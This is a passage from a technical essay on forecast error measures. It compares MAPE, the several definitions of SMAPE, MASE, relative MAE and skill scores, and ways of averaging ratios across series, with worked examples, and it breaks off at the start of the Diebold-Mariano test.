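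MAPE fails when an actual value is zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) applied four simple forecasting methods to real series, including monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. These two series contain exact zeros, so their percentage errors were infinite or undefined. Before forecasting, Ebrahim and colleagues adjusted two of their nine simulated processes to keep the values well above zero and avoid this problem. MAPE was still undefined for their slow-selling items, where zeros are unavoidable.

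Values close to zero also inflate percentage errors. If the electricity price is 1 euro and the forecast is 3, the percentage error is 200. If the price is 100 euros and the forecast is 130, the percentage error is only 30, although the error in euros is 15 times as large. The cheapest hours can therefore determine which method has the lowest MAPE. Davydenko and Fildes found the same pattern in 6,882 monthly sales forecasts for 412 consumer products, where many percentage errors exceeded 100 because sales were low, not because the errors did much damage.

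MAPE also has a bias towards low forecasts, because the error is divided by the actual value, which the forecaster doesn't know in advance. Suppose the forecast is 100. If the actual value turns out to be 150, the error is 33 percent, and if it turns out to be 50, the error is 100 percent. Both outcomes are 50 away from the forecast, but the percentage error is three times as large for the low one, so the forecaster can reduce the expected error by aiming low. For a given actual value, high and low forecasts are penalized equally, so forecasts of 110 and 90 both have an error of 10 percent when the actual value is 100.

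Davydenko and Fildes illustrate the size of the effect with an example from Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in which the values vary evenly between 10 and 50. The best forecast under MAE is the median, 30. Under MAPE it is about 22. *MAPE and Beyond*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the general rule, which is that the best forecast under MAPE is a weighted median in which each outcome $y$ has weight $1/y$. An outcome of 10 therefore counts five times as much as one of 50. To find the weighted median $x$, set the total weight below it equal to the total weight above it:

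$$\int_{10}^{x} \frac{dy}{y} = \int_{x}^{50} \frac{dy}{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{x}{10} = \ln\frac{50}{x} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \sqrt{10 \times 50} \approx 22.4$$

Forecasting 22.4 lowers the expected MAPE from 44.1 to 38.2 percent but raises the MAE from 10 to 11.5. The forecast is 7.6 units too low on average, so a shop that relied on it would repeatedly run out of stock.

In an opinion piece for the practitioners' journal Foresight (2025), Patrick Bower argues that MAPE's asymmetry, which rewards low forecasts, affects forecasters' behaviour much less than other influences do. He may be right about people, but software that chooses among models by MAPE alone will tend to select those that forecast low.

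MAPE also mixes a forecaster's skill with the randomness of the series. Suppose customers buy independently, so that sales follow a Poisson distribution, and the forecaster knows the true average. The typical error is then about 0.8 times the square root of that average. For a product that sells 10,000 a week, this is 80 units, or 0.8 percent of average sales. If the company splits the product into 100 varieties that sell 100 each, the error is 8 units on each, or 8 percent. The percentage rises tenfold even though the forecaster still knows the true average for every variety.

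In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin raises this difficulty about a survey by McCarthy and colleagues (2006), which suggested that companies' average MAPE had risen from about 15 to 24 percent over two decades. Companies had widened their product ranges in that period, so each product may have sold less. If the errors were pure Poisson noise, a fall of about 60 percent in sales per product would explain the whole rise. The survey also received only 86 replies to 480 questionnaires, so it is weak evidence that forecasting skill declined.

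### One name for several formulas

Symmetric MAPE, or SMAPE, is an attempt to remove the bias towards low forecasts. In its most sensible form, it divides each absolute error by the average of the absolute actual value and the absolute forecast:

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{(|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|)/2}$$

Rob Hyndman traces the formula's history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985, without the absolute values in the denominator. Flores published a version half as large in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 and took the absolute value of the sum in the denominator. Makridakis and Hibon returned to Armstrong's formula in their 2000 report on the M3 competition. Chen and Yang gave the form above, without the factor of 100, in a 2004 working paper.

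The versions of SMAPE agree when all the values are positive, except that Flores's differs by a factor of two. They can differ widely when a forecast is negative.

| Version | Divisor | Actual 100, forecast 110 | Actual 1, forecast −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985), Makridakis and Hibon (2000) | $(y + \hat{y})/2$ | 9.5% | −600% |
| Flores (1986) | $y + \hat{y}$ | 4.8% | −300% |
| Makridakis (1993) | $\lvert y + \hat{y}\rvert/2$ | 9.5% | 600% |
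| Chen and Yang (2004) | $(\lvert y\rvert + \lvert\hat{y}\rvert)/2$ | 9.5% | 200% |

When SMAPE is negative, a wrong forecast scores better than a perfect one. Hyndman and Koehler obtained negative SMAPEs on their real series. The M3 competition could have had the same problem, because its data were all positive but some of the forecasts were not. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions of SMAPE.

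SMAPE still has conflicting definitions. The documentation for the *SMAPE* function in the permetrics software library calls the measure notorious for them and offers four variants. A reader who finds a SMAPE of 6 percent in one study and 12 percent in another should first check whether the studies used the same divisor.

### Equal misses, unequal scores

SMAPE is symmetric in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves the score unchanged. An actual of 100 with a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent, and so does an actual of 150 with a forecast of 100. But the actual value is fixed when the analyst scores a forecast, so it matters more that equal misses above and below it get different scores, as Goodwin and Lawton showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999). The table gives the scores of several forecasts when the actual value is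 100.

| Forecast | Absolute error | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 200% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900% | 163.6% |

When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has a SMAPE of 66.7 percent and a forecast of 150 only 40 percent, although both miss by 50. A forecast of twice the actual value gets the same score as a forecast of half of it. A forecast of 1,000 gets a better score than a forecast of zero, despite missing by nine times as much. Tabataba et al. (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, describe SMAPE as significantly biased towards large forecasts.

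The word "symmetric" in SMAPE's name still misleads people. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey for machine-learning researchers, states that overestimates and underestimates of the same size contribute equally to SMAPE, and recommends it where the two are equally costly. The table shows that they contribute equally only when the error is zero. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the real asymmetry may suit users for whom a shortage costs more than a surplus. However, the ratio between the two penalties depends on the size of the miss relative to the actual, not on the user's costs. For an actual of 100, SMAPE penalizes a shortage 1.67 times as much as a surplus when the miss is 50, but only 1.1 times as much when the miss is 10. A company that knows its costs can use them to weight the errors instead.

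### Zeros and slow-selling items

SMAPE avoids the division by zero that makes MAPE undefined, but the result is hardly more useful. When the actual value is zero, the error and the sum in the divisor both equal the size of the forecast, so every non-zero forecast scores 200 percent. In a week with no sales, a forecast of 0.01 drills scores the same as a forecast of 1,000.

If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, SMAPE is 0/0, so the analyst needs a rule for that case, and *Phorecaster365* calls for an explicit one. The choice of rule can change which method scores better. Suppose a spare part sells 0, 0, 0 and 4 units over four weeks, and one method forecasts zero every week while another forecasts the mean, 1.

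| Forecast | SMAPE, 0/0 counted as 0 | SMAPE, 0/0 weeks left out | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every week | 50% | 200% | 1.0 | 4 |
| 1 every week | 180% | 180% | 1.5 | 3 |

If the software counts 0/0 as a perfect score, the forecast of zero wins easily. If it leaves those weeks out, the forecast of zero is scored only on the week with a sale, and it loses. The ranking therefore depends on the software's rule, and a user may never learn which one it used. Leaving the weeks out is also unfair because it scores the two forecasts on different dates.

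MAE prefers the forecast of zero in this example too, because the median is zero. SMAPE can prefer it even when the median is not. Suppose an item has no sales in 46 percent of weeks, and in the others sales vary evenly between 10 and 50. The median is about 13. The best positive forecast scores 200 percent in the weeks without sales and about 35 percent on average in the rest:

$$0.46 \times 200 + 0.54 \times 35.3 \approx 111$$

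For an item that sells in about 54 percent of weeks, a forecast of zero has a SMAPE of 200 percent in the weeks with sales and 0 in the others, if 0/0 counts as 0. The average is 108 percent. An analyst choosing by SMAPE would pick this forecast over any method that averages more than 108 percent, even though the item sells in most weeks.

Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this reward for forecasts of zero among SMAPE's shortcomings. He also notes that for counts, such as units sold, SMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts. If weekly sales are equally likely to be 1 or 2, a forecast of 1.5 scores 40 percent against a sale of 1 and 28.6 percent against a sale of 2, an average of 34.3. A forecast of either 1 or 2 averages 33.3. A planner who needs 150 units for the next hundred weeks would therefore get a better SMAPE by forecasting 1 or 2 every week,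 for a total of 100 or 200.

### Temperatures and other arbitrary zeros

Percentage errors make sense only if zero means that there is none of the quantity, as it does for sales but not for temperatures in Celsius. If the actual temperature is 1 °C and the forecast is 2 °C, the SMAPE is 1/1.5, or 66.7 percent. For the same two temperatures, the SMAPE is 5.2 percent in Fahrenheit (33.8 and 35.6) and 0.36 percent in kelvin (274.15 and 275.15).

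*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) presents SMAPE as directly comparable across series with different units or magnitudes, but warns that it becomes unstable near zero. The comparison across units works for sales in euros and dollars, because converting between them multiplies every value by the same number. It fails when the conversion also adds a constant, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, or when an index has an arbitrary starting point.

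SMAPE also misleads on series that cross zero, such as profits, share returns and winter temperatures. When the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, the distance between them equals the sum of their absolute values, so the forecast's SMAPE is always 200 percent, the worst possible score. A forecast of 0.1 °C for an actual temperature of −0.1 °C therefore scores the same as a forecast of 20 °C for an actual temperature of −20 °C.

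### Attempts to repair the formula

One repair stops the divisor from becoming too small. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a modified SMAPE that Suilin introduced in 2017, which scores each error as

$$\frac{200\,|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(|y| + |\hat{y}| + \epsilon,\; 0.5 + \epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.1. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses a variant of this kind, also with 0.1, because both of its demand data sets contain values close to zero. With the modified formula, a forecast of 0.1 for an actual of zero scores 33 percent instead of 200, and 0/0 becomes 0.

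However, the modified measure depends on scale again. Suppose actual sales are 0.2 tonnes and the forecast is 0.1 tonnes. Ordinary SMAPE is 66.7 percent. The modified version gives 33.3 percent in tonnes, where the floor of 0.6 applies, and 66.6 percent in kilograms, where it does not. Hewamalage and colleagues object that no single threshold can suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They also point out that the asymmetry remains wherever the values are too large for the floor to apply.

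Researchers are still trying to fix SMAPE. In a special feature on the measure in the third-quarter 2025 issue of Foresight, Slawek Smyl proposed another modified version for series with many zeros. Kolassa replied that forecasters should use simulations to find out which forecasts score best under any error measure before adopting it. It takes only a few lines of code to draw values from a plausible distribution, score a range of constant forecasts and see which one scores best. For the slow-selling item above, this would have shown that the best-scoring forecast was zero.

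### The case for keeping SMAPE

One advantage of SMAPE is its upper limit of 200 percent, which keeps a single date from dominating an average. If the actual value is 0.01 and the forecast is 1, the percentage error is 9,900 percent, while the SMAPE is 196 percent. In a backtest with 100 forecasts, that date would add 99 points to the MAPE but only about 2 to the SMAPE. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) keeps the measure despite its instability because it is easy to interpret. *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, derives the formula mathematically, so it is not entirely arbitrary.

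It also behaves much better than MAPE on positive series that stay well away from zero. The table gives the expected score of three constant forecasts, again for values that vary evenly between 10 and 50.

| Forecast | MAE | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4, best under MAPE | 11.5 | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| 30, best under MAE | 10.0 | 44.1% | 35.3% |
| 30.5, best under SMAPE | 10.0 | 44.8% | 35.3% |

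The best forecast under SMAPE is only half a unit above the median, so using SMAPE to choose between methods would do almost no harm. The bias grows when the values come closer to zero. If they vary evenly between 0 and 50, the best forecast is 25 under MAE and about 27.8 under SMAPE, which is 11 percent too high. MAPE does far worse in that case, since its expected value is infinite for any positive forecast and the best choice is zero. For errors of a few percent, the difference between the measures hardly matters. Against an actual of 100, forecasts of 99 and 101 have SMAPEs of 1.005 and 0.995 percent.

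The other argument for SMAPE is that the M3 and M4 competitions used it, so researchers can compare a new method's SMAPE with published results. Hyndman replies that this is unnecessary for M3, because a public software package contains all the submitted forecasts and anyone can rescore them with a better measure. He otherwise sees little point in SMAPE, and would use MAPE where it makes sense, or scaled errors.

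Kolassa goes further and concludes that SMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous". The examples here mostly support him. SMAPE nearly matches MAPE on large positive values with small errors, and on series with zeros or negative values it can rank a useless forecast first. It does improve on MAPE for positive series with large errors, though MAE rewards the median forecast without any bias. *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality* omits both percentage measures because some of its hourly concentrations are close to zero, and reports MAE and RMSE for its one location instead.

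An analyst who must report SMAPE should give the formula and the rule for 0/0, and check that no series has zeros, negative values or an arbitrary zero point. The same table should show the SMAPE of a naive forecast. The M4 competition ranked methods by an overall weighted average, which divides a method's SMAPE by that of the naive benchmark Naive2, does the same for MASE and averages the two ratios. Dividing by the benchmark makes the score easier to judge, but the SMAPE ratio still penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount.

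## Dividing errors by those of a naive forecast

Percentage errors divide by the value of the series, so they become very large near zero and undefined at zero. Dividing by the error of a naive forecast usually avoids the problem, because a product that sells nothing in some weeks can still have sales that change a good deal from week to week. The scaled error also compares the model with the naive forecast, but the meaning of the comparison depends on which naive errors go into the denominator.

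### Three ratios and their denominators

Hyndman and Koehler introduced the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the model's MAE in the test by the average one-step change in the data used for fitting. If there are $n$ test errors and $T$ fitting observations,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

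The denominator is the MAE of the persistence forecast on the fitting data, where each value is forecast from the one before, so it uses no test values. For seasonal series, analysts usually replace $y_{t-1}$ with $y_{t-m}$, the value one season earlier, and average the $T - m$ absolute differences. The denominator is then the MAE of the seasonal naive forecast on the same data.

Relative MAE has the same numerator, but its denominator is the naive forecast's MAE on the test data, computed over the same origins and leads as the model's. The skill score is one minus relative MAE.

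The bicycle shop's sales from January to April were 120, 126, 123 and 130, so the absolute monthly changes were 6, 3 and 7, which average 5.33. In the three test months, the imaginary model had an MAE of 5.33 and persistence had an MAE of 5.

| Measure | Denominator | Value for the model |
|---|---|---|
| MASE | 5.33, the average change from January to April | 1.00 |
| Relative MAE | 5.00, the MAE of persistence from May to July | 1.07 |
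| Skill score | 5.00, as for relative MAE | −0.07 |

Skill scores can use other measures of error. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_f - A_r}{A_p - A_r}$$

where $A_f$, $A_r$ and $A_p$ are the scores of the forecast, the reference forecast and a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast has an MAE and an MSE of zero, so for both measures the formula reduces to one minus the ratio. An MAE of 3 against a reference of 4 gives a skill of 0.25, and the errors are a quarter smaller on average. MSEs of 3 and 4 also give 0.25, but the RMSE is only 13 percent smaller. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the error measure.

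### The case for MASE

MASE has no units. Counting screws in boxes of 1,000 instead of individually divides both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. Unlike SMAPE, MASE is also the same whether temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Both parts of the ratio are built from differences, so the 32 added in the conversion cancels out within each difference, and the factor of 1.8 cancels in the ratio.

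MASE can be used with zeros and negative values because it never divides by an individual value. It penalizes a forecast that is 10 too high as much as one that is 10 too low, and it penalizes equal errors the same in busy and quiet months.

Hyndman and Koehler compared many measures on three real series, including the share returns and lubricant sales on which percentage errors failed. MASE was the only measure they could use on all three. Measures that divide each error by persistence's error for the same date failed on the third series, from the M3 competition. Persistence has no error when two consecutive values are equal, so the ratio is infinite or undefined. Even without exact zeros, the ratio can be so erratic that it has no well-defined mean.

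Relative MAE is steadier because it averages the errors before dividing, but it needs several forecasts of each series. A single origin gives only one error per lead, so relative MAE for that lead is again a ratio of two single errors. MASE can still be used because its denominator is calculated from the whole history.

This argument matters less in a rolling-origin backtest. For example, Neupane's 48 origins give 48 errors per lead for each home, for both the model and the naive forecast. When an analyst has that many errors and wants to know whether a model beat persistence, relative MAE is a more direct measure.

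### A MASE below 1 is not a win over persistence

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) correctly interprets a MASE below 1 as better than the average naive forecast on the fitting data. When the denominator comes from earlier data, a value below 1 does not establish that the model beat the naive forecast on the test data, though people often read it that way. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) gives this mistaken reading as a general rule. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) applies it to death rates in 30 countries and concludes that all three of its models outperform the naive benchmark, which may well be true but does not follow from their MASE values.

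The test period may be calmer or more turbulent than the fitting period, so a MASE of 1.00 may not mean a tie with persistence. In the bicycle example, the model has a MASE of 1.00, but persistence has a MASE of 5/5.33, or 0.94. A model with an MAE of 5.2 would have a MASE of 0.98 and would still do worse than persistence.

The horizon makes a bigger difference. The usual denominator is a one-step error, while the forecasts may reach many steps ahead. For a random walk with normally distributed changes, the expected absolute error of persistence at lead $h$ is $\sqrt{h}$ times its error at lead 1. Persistence therefore has a MASE of about 1 at lead 1, 1.7 at lead 3 and 3.5 at lead 12, with an average of 2.4 over the first twelve leads. At lead 100 its MASE is 10, so persistence would fail under the rule in the review of long-term forecasting, even though it is the best possible forecast for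 this series.

For series that return to their mean, persistence's MASE eventually stops growing with the horizon. In a first-order autoregression, it levels off at about 1.4 when $\varphi$ = 0.5 and at 4.5 when $\varphi$ = 0.95. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that, because MASE depends on the horizon, it also can't be compared across data sets with different horizons.

The simplest remedy is to report the naive forecast's MASE beside the model's. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) explains that on the M4 monthly data, the seasonal naive forecast's MASE compares its test errors with its past errors. If the naive forecast's MASE is 1.3, for example, a method with a MASE of 1.1 has a MASE about 15 percent lower. For one series and one denominator, dividing the model's MASE by the naive forecast's gives relative MAE exactly, because the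 denominators cancel. Analysts can also calculate relative MAE directly.

Hewamalage and colleagues describe another remedy, scaling the errors by naive errors on the fitting data at the same leads as the forecasts. This removes the growth with the horizon but not the difference between the two periods, and they warn that it is more complicated and harder to interpret.

The M5 retail backtest by Sprangers and colleagues includes the naive forecast's MASE. AutoETS automatically selects an exponential-smoothing model, and Croston's method is designed for slow-selling items. LightGBM is a decision-tree model and NHITS is a neural network. The last two columns come from the final origin. WRMSSE is the M5 competition's measure, which scales squared errors, weights them by sales and includes totals for stores, states and the whole company.

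| Method | MASE | MASE divided by seasonal naive's | WRMSSE | Total forecast as a share of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 1.00 | 0.847 | 99% |
| NHITS | 0.874 | 0.73 | 1.888 | 70% |
| AutoETS | 1.050 | 0.88 | 0.673 | 99% |
| Croston | 1.073 | 0.90 | 0.957 | 103% |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.31 | 1.045 | 106% |

AutoETS and Croston's method both did better than the seasonal naive forecast, even though their MASE is above 1. People often misread a MASE above 1 as meaning that a method did worse than the naive forecast, and on that reading only NHITS would have beaten it.

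MASE, like MAE, can reward forecasts that are too low for slow-selling items, as the NHITS results also show. NHITS had the best MASE and the worst WRMSSE, and its forecasts added up to only 70 percent of actual sales, so a retailer that picked the method with the lowest MASE would have ordered far too little stock. NHITS was trained to minimise absolute error, which may explain the low forecasts, but Sprangers and colleagues say that confirming this would require retraining the network with a different objective.

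### When the denominator moves or nearly vanishes

In a rolling-origin backtest, the fitting data change at every origin, so the analyst must decide whether the denominator should change too. Sprangers and colleagues recalculated it at each origin from all the earlier data.

Suppose a price typically moves by 2 a month for four years and then by 10. When the larger moves begin, persistence has a one-step MASE of 5. A year later, an expanding window holds 48 small changes and 12 large ones, so the denominator has risen from 2 to 3.6 and the MASE has fallen to 2.8. The errors are still as large, but forecasting would appear to have become easier on a chart of MASE by origin.

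A changing denominator also gives some origins more weight than others. In this example, the denominator is 1 at the first origin and 4 at the second:

| Model | Error, first origin | Error, second origin | MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.75 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.00 |

On a single series, model B has the lower MAE but model A has the lower MASE. Calculating the MASE denominator once, from the data before the first origin, gives the models the same ranking on both metrics.

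A nearly flat history is more dangerous. Suppose a product sold 101 units in one month and 100 in each of the other 24. Two of the 24 monthly changes are 1 unit in size and the rest are zero, so the denominator is 0.083. A forecast that misses by 5 units then has a MASE of 60. If 99 other products each have a MASE of 1, this product raises the mean to 1.59. If its sales had never changed, the denominator would be zero and the MASE undefined.

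Sprangers and colleagues set no lower limit on the denominator, but tiny denominators probably had little effect on their averages, because resampling whole series moved the seasonal naive forecast's mean MASE only between 1.175 and 1.229. An analyst with fewer series should check for very small denominators before averaging. Dropping the affected series for every method and reporting how many were dropped is safer than letting one of them determine the ranking.

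Short histories make the denominator unreliable even when it isn't tiny. With 24 monthly observations and a yearly season, it is calculated from only 12 differences. In one of the seasonal simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, a history this short made the denominator vary by about a third from one simulated series to the next, compared with 9 percent for 200 observations. Ratios between two methods on the same series were affected much less.

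### Noisy skill scores

The denominator of relative MAE has its own weakness, because persistence may happen to do very well on a few test dates. Wheatcroft worked out the effect for two methods that are equally accurate, with independent and normally distributed errors. The true MSE skill is zero, but the expected skill over $N$ forecasts is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-2}$$

The expected skill is −0.25 for 10 forecasts, −0.09 for 24 and −0.02 for 100. It is negative because skill scores have an upper limit but no lower one, as in the Elche study. The bias should be smaller in a typical backtest, because a sudden jump in the series increases the errors of both the model and persistence, so their errors are correlated. Pooling all the errors for a series before dividing reduces the bias, but averaging the skill scores of many short periods does not.

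Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two raw scores, which has no such bias. That works well for one series, but the difference has units again, so it can't be averaged across screws and drills.

He also objects that skill scores measure progress towards a perfect forecast, which is usually unattainable. For a first-order autoregression with $\varphi$ = 0.95, the best possible one-step forecast has an MSE skill of only 0.025 over persistence. A model with a skill of 0.02 would look poor on a scale that ends at 1, although it would have achieved 80% of the possible gain.

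### Averaging ratios across series

A backtest with many series produces a ratio for each, but the analyst usually wants a single figure. The obvious choice is the arithmetic mean, which MASE uses. Davydenko and Fildes show that, for forecasts at a fixed lead from several origins, MASE is equivalent to dividing each series' MAE by that series' scale and averaging the ratios, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts.

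They object to this with a simple example. A model halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another, so its ratios are 1/2 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the model is worse. If the model becomes the baseline instead, the naive forecast's ratios are 2 and 1/2, which also average 1.25, so each method looks 25 percent worse when the other is the baseline.

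The geometric mean multiplies the $m$ ratios and takes the $m$-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i\right)^{1/m} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln r_i\right)$$

The geometric mean of the error ratios 1/2 and 2 is 1, whichever method is the baseline. Changing the baseline multiplies every method's geometric mean by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

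Here are both means for the screws and drills, where the average MAE had put model 1 first:

| Method | Ratio to persistence, screws | Ratio to persistence, drills | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Model 2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Both means rank model 2 first and model 1 behind persistence. Neither accounts for the wholesaler selling a thousand times as many screws as drills.

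Davydenko and Fildes overstate the case when they call logarithms the only correct way to average ratios. Suppose the cost of an error in each series is proportional to its size relative to the naive error. Halving the error in one series then saves half a unit, while doubling it in another adds a whole unit. The business is worse off, as the arithmetic mean of 1.25 correctly shows. The geometric mean is better for comparing methods across unrelated series, where no such cost exists.

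Their own measure, the average relative MAE, is a geometric mean of the relative MAEs of all series, weighted by the number of forecasts in each series. They applied it to consumer-product sales forecasts that experts had adjusted by hand, with the software's original forecasts as the baseline.

| Measure | Raised forecasts, before | After | Lowered forecasts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
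| MAPE | 38.9% | 61.5% | 70.5% | 45.1% |
| MASE | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

When the experts raised a forecast, they made it much less accurate as measured by MAPE, made no difference as measured by MASE, and reduced the error by 4 percent as measured by the average relative MAE. The MAPE result is the least trustworthy because MAPE penalises high forecasts so heavily. The other two results are close, and the small difference between them could come from the averaging or from the different denominators. Lowering forecasts helped a great deal by all three measures.

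### One near-perfect series

The geometric mean is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very large ratios but more sensitive to very small ones. Suppose a model's MAE is 1.5 times that of persistence on nine series and one hundredth of it on the tenth. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.91, which suggests a 9 percent improvement, although the model was worse than persistence on nine of the ten series. The arithmetic mean is 1.35. If the model made no error on the tenth series, the geometric mean would be zero, the best possible score, regardless of the other nine.

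This can happen when one series follows a fixed timetable that the model learns exactly, or when a data leak gives the model the values it is supposed to forecast for one series.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, limits this distortion by clipping. It averages each model's MASE within a task and divides the average by that of the seasonal naive forecast. Ratios below 0.01 are set to 0.01, and those above 100 are set to 100. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the clipped ratios. Clipping prevents a perfect result from making the geometric mean zero, but it would leave the ten-series example unchanged because the smallest ratio there is already 0.01. With 100 tasks, one perfect result and 99 ties would give a skill score of about 0.045, so the distortion is modest in a large benchmark.

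When a model crashed or ran out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues gave it the baseline's error, a ratio of 1. A model that would have done worse than the baseline therefore gets a better score by crashing, so readers should ask how many results are missing.

The skill score in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) is also based on a geometric mean of ratios, but its reference is persistence. On seasonal data, a skill of 0.3 may be a much smaller achievement there than in the benchmark by Shchur and colleagues.

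Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the largest and smallest 5 percent of the logarithms when the ratios include extreme values. In the ten-series example, dropping the highest and lowest ratios gives a geometric mean of 1.5. Trimming can also remove real failures, so it is worth checking the dropped series before ignoring them.

### Total volume, ranks and the share of series won

Total volume is rarely near zero, so dividing total absolute error by it avoids most problems with small denominators, but large series dominate the result, as they do in a pooled MAE. Averaging a separate ratio for each series prevents large series from dominating. However, dividing by a series' mean assumes that the mean is stable, as Davydenko and Fildes note, so the ratio can mislead when a series has a strong trend or seasonal pattern.

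An analyst can avoid denominators by ranking the methods on each series by MAE and averaging each method's ranks. On the screws and drills, model 2 has an average rank of 1.5, model 1 has 2 and persistence has 2.5. Hewamalage and colleagues consider ranking a robust way to compare methods on series of different scale. But a method that is slightly better on almost every series and much worse on one will still have the best average rank.

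Average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the test. Suppose method A beats method B on two series out of three, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If we add two slightly worse copies of B that always finish just behind it, A falls from second to fourth on the series it lost, and its average rank becomes 2. B's average rank is still 1.67, so B is now first, although A still beats it on two series out of three. This is a risk when a benchmark includes several versions of the same model.

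The average win rate, which both benchmarks report beside the skill score, has the same weakness. It is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, over all tasks, that the model wins, and a tie counts as half a win. In the example, it is 67 percent for A and 78 percent for B. When every task includes the same methods, the average win rate always ranks them in the same order as the average rank.

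The share of series on which a model beats persistence does not change when other methods are added to the test. It can be misleading if ties do not count as half a win. Many forecasts of slow-selling items are identical, so a model might tie with persistence on 60 percent of series, win on 30 percent and lose on 10 percent. Reporting that it "beat persistence on 30 percent of series" makes it sound like a failure, although it wins three times as often as it loses. Hyndman and Koehler left such counts out of their comparison because they do not measure the size of the errors.

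For the same reason, it helps to report both the average ratio and the number of series on which the forecast beats the naive one. In the ten-series example, seeing a geometric mean of 0.91 and a win on only one series would prompt readers to check the individual ratios.

| Measure | What it assumes | Where it fails | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE averaged over series | An error of one unit costs the same everywhere | Series with different units or scales; rewards forecasts of zero for slow-selling items | One series, or errors with a common cost |
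| MAPE | Values are positive and well above zero | Zeros and small values; rewards low forecasts | Explaining small errors on large volumes to managers |
| SMAPE | Values are positive | Zeros and changes of sign; unequal penalties for equal misses | Comparison with published M3 and M4 results |
| Total error divided by total volume | Errors matter in proportion to volume | Hides poor forecasts of small series | A single figure for a whole business |
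| MASE | Past changes are a fair yardstick for the test | Flat or short histories; long horizons, if readers take 1 to mean a tie; rewards forecasts of zero, like MAE | Series with different units, or few test errors |
| Relative MAE and skill score | The naive forecast has enough test errors to average | Tests in which the naive forecast is almost perfect; a weak baseline | Whether a model beat the naive forecast on one series |
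| Arithmetic mean of ratios | Costs are proportional to error relative to the naive forecast | A few huge ratios dominate; the ranking can depend on the baseline | Exposing severe failures |
| Geometric mean of ratios | Halving one error makes up for doubling another | One near-perfect series can mask many poor ones | Ranking methods over many unrelated series |
| Average rank | The set of competing methods is sensible | Near-copies of a method change the order; ignores the size of errors | A check that does not depend on scale |
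| Share of series won | Every win counts equally | Many ties; rare but disastrous losses | Checking whether a few series produce the average gain |

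## Whether a gain over persistence is more than chance

Even if two methods are equally accurate in the long run, one will nearly always have a lower error in a backtest. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) compares two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional forecasters with an MSE of 1.80 and one from bond prices with an MSE of 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but it might be "truly superior or merely lucky". The test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 is now the standard way to tell a real difference in accuracy from chance.

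### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test needs only the errors of the two methods, so it also works for surveys, expert judgement and commercial software whose workings nobody outside the company knows. For a model and persistence at one lead $h$, with forecasts from $K$ successive origins, it runs as follows:

1. Compute each method's loss at every origin, such as its absolute or squared error.
2. Subtract the model's loss from that of persistence. The difference, $d_t$, is positive when the model did better.
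3. Average the differences to get $\bar d$.
4. Estimate the standard error of this average, allowing for correlation between neighbouring origins.
5. Divide the average by its standard error.

In symbols,

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/K}} \qquad\qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

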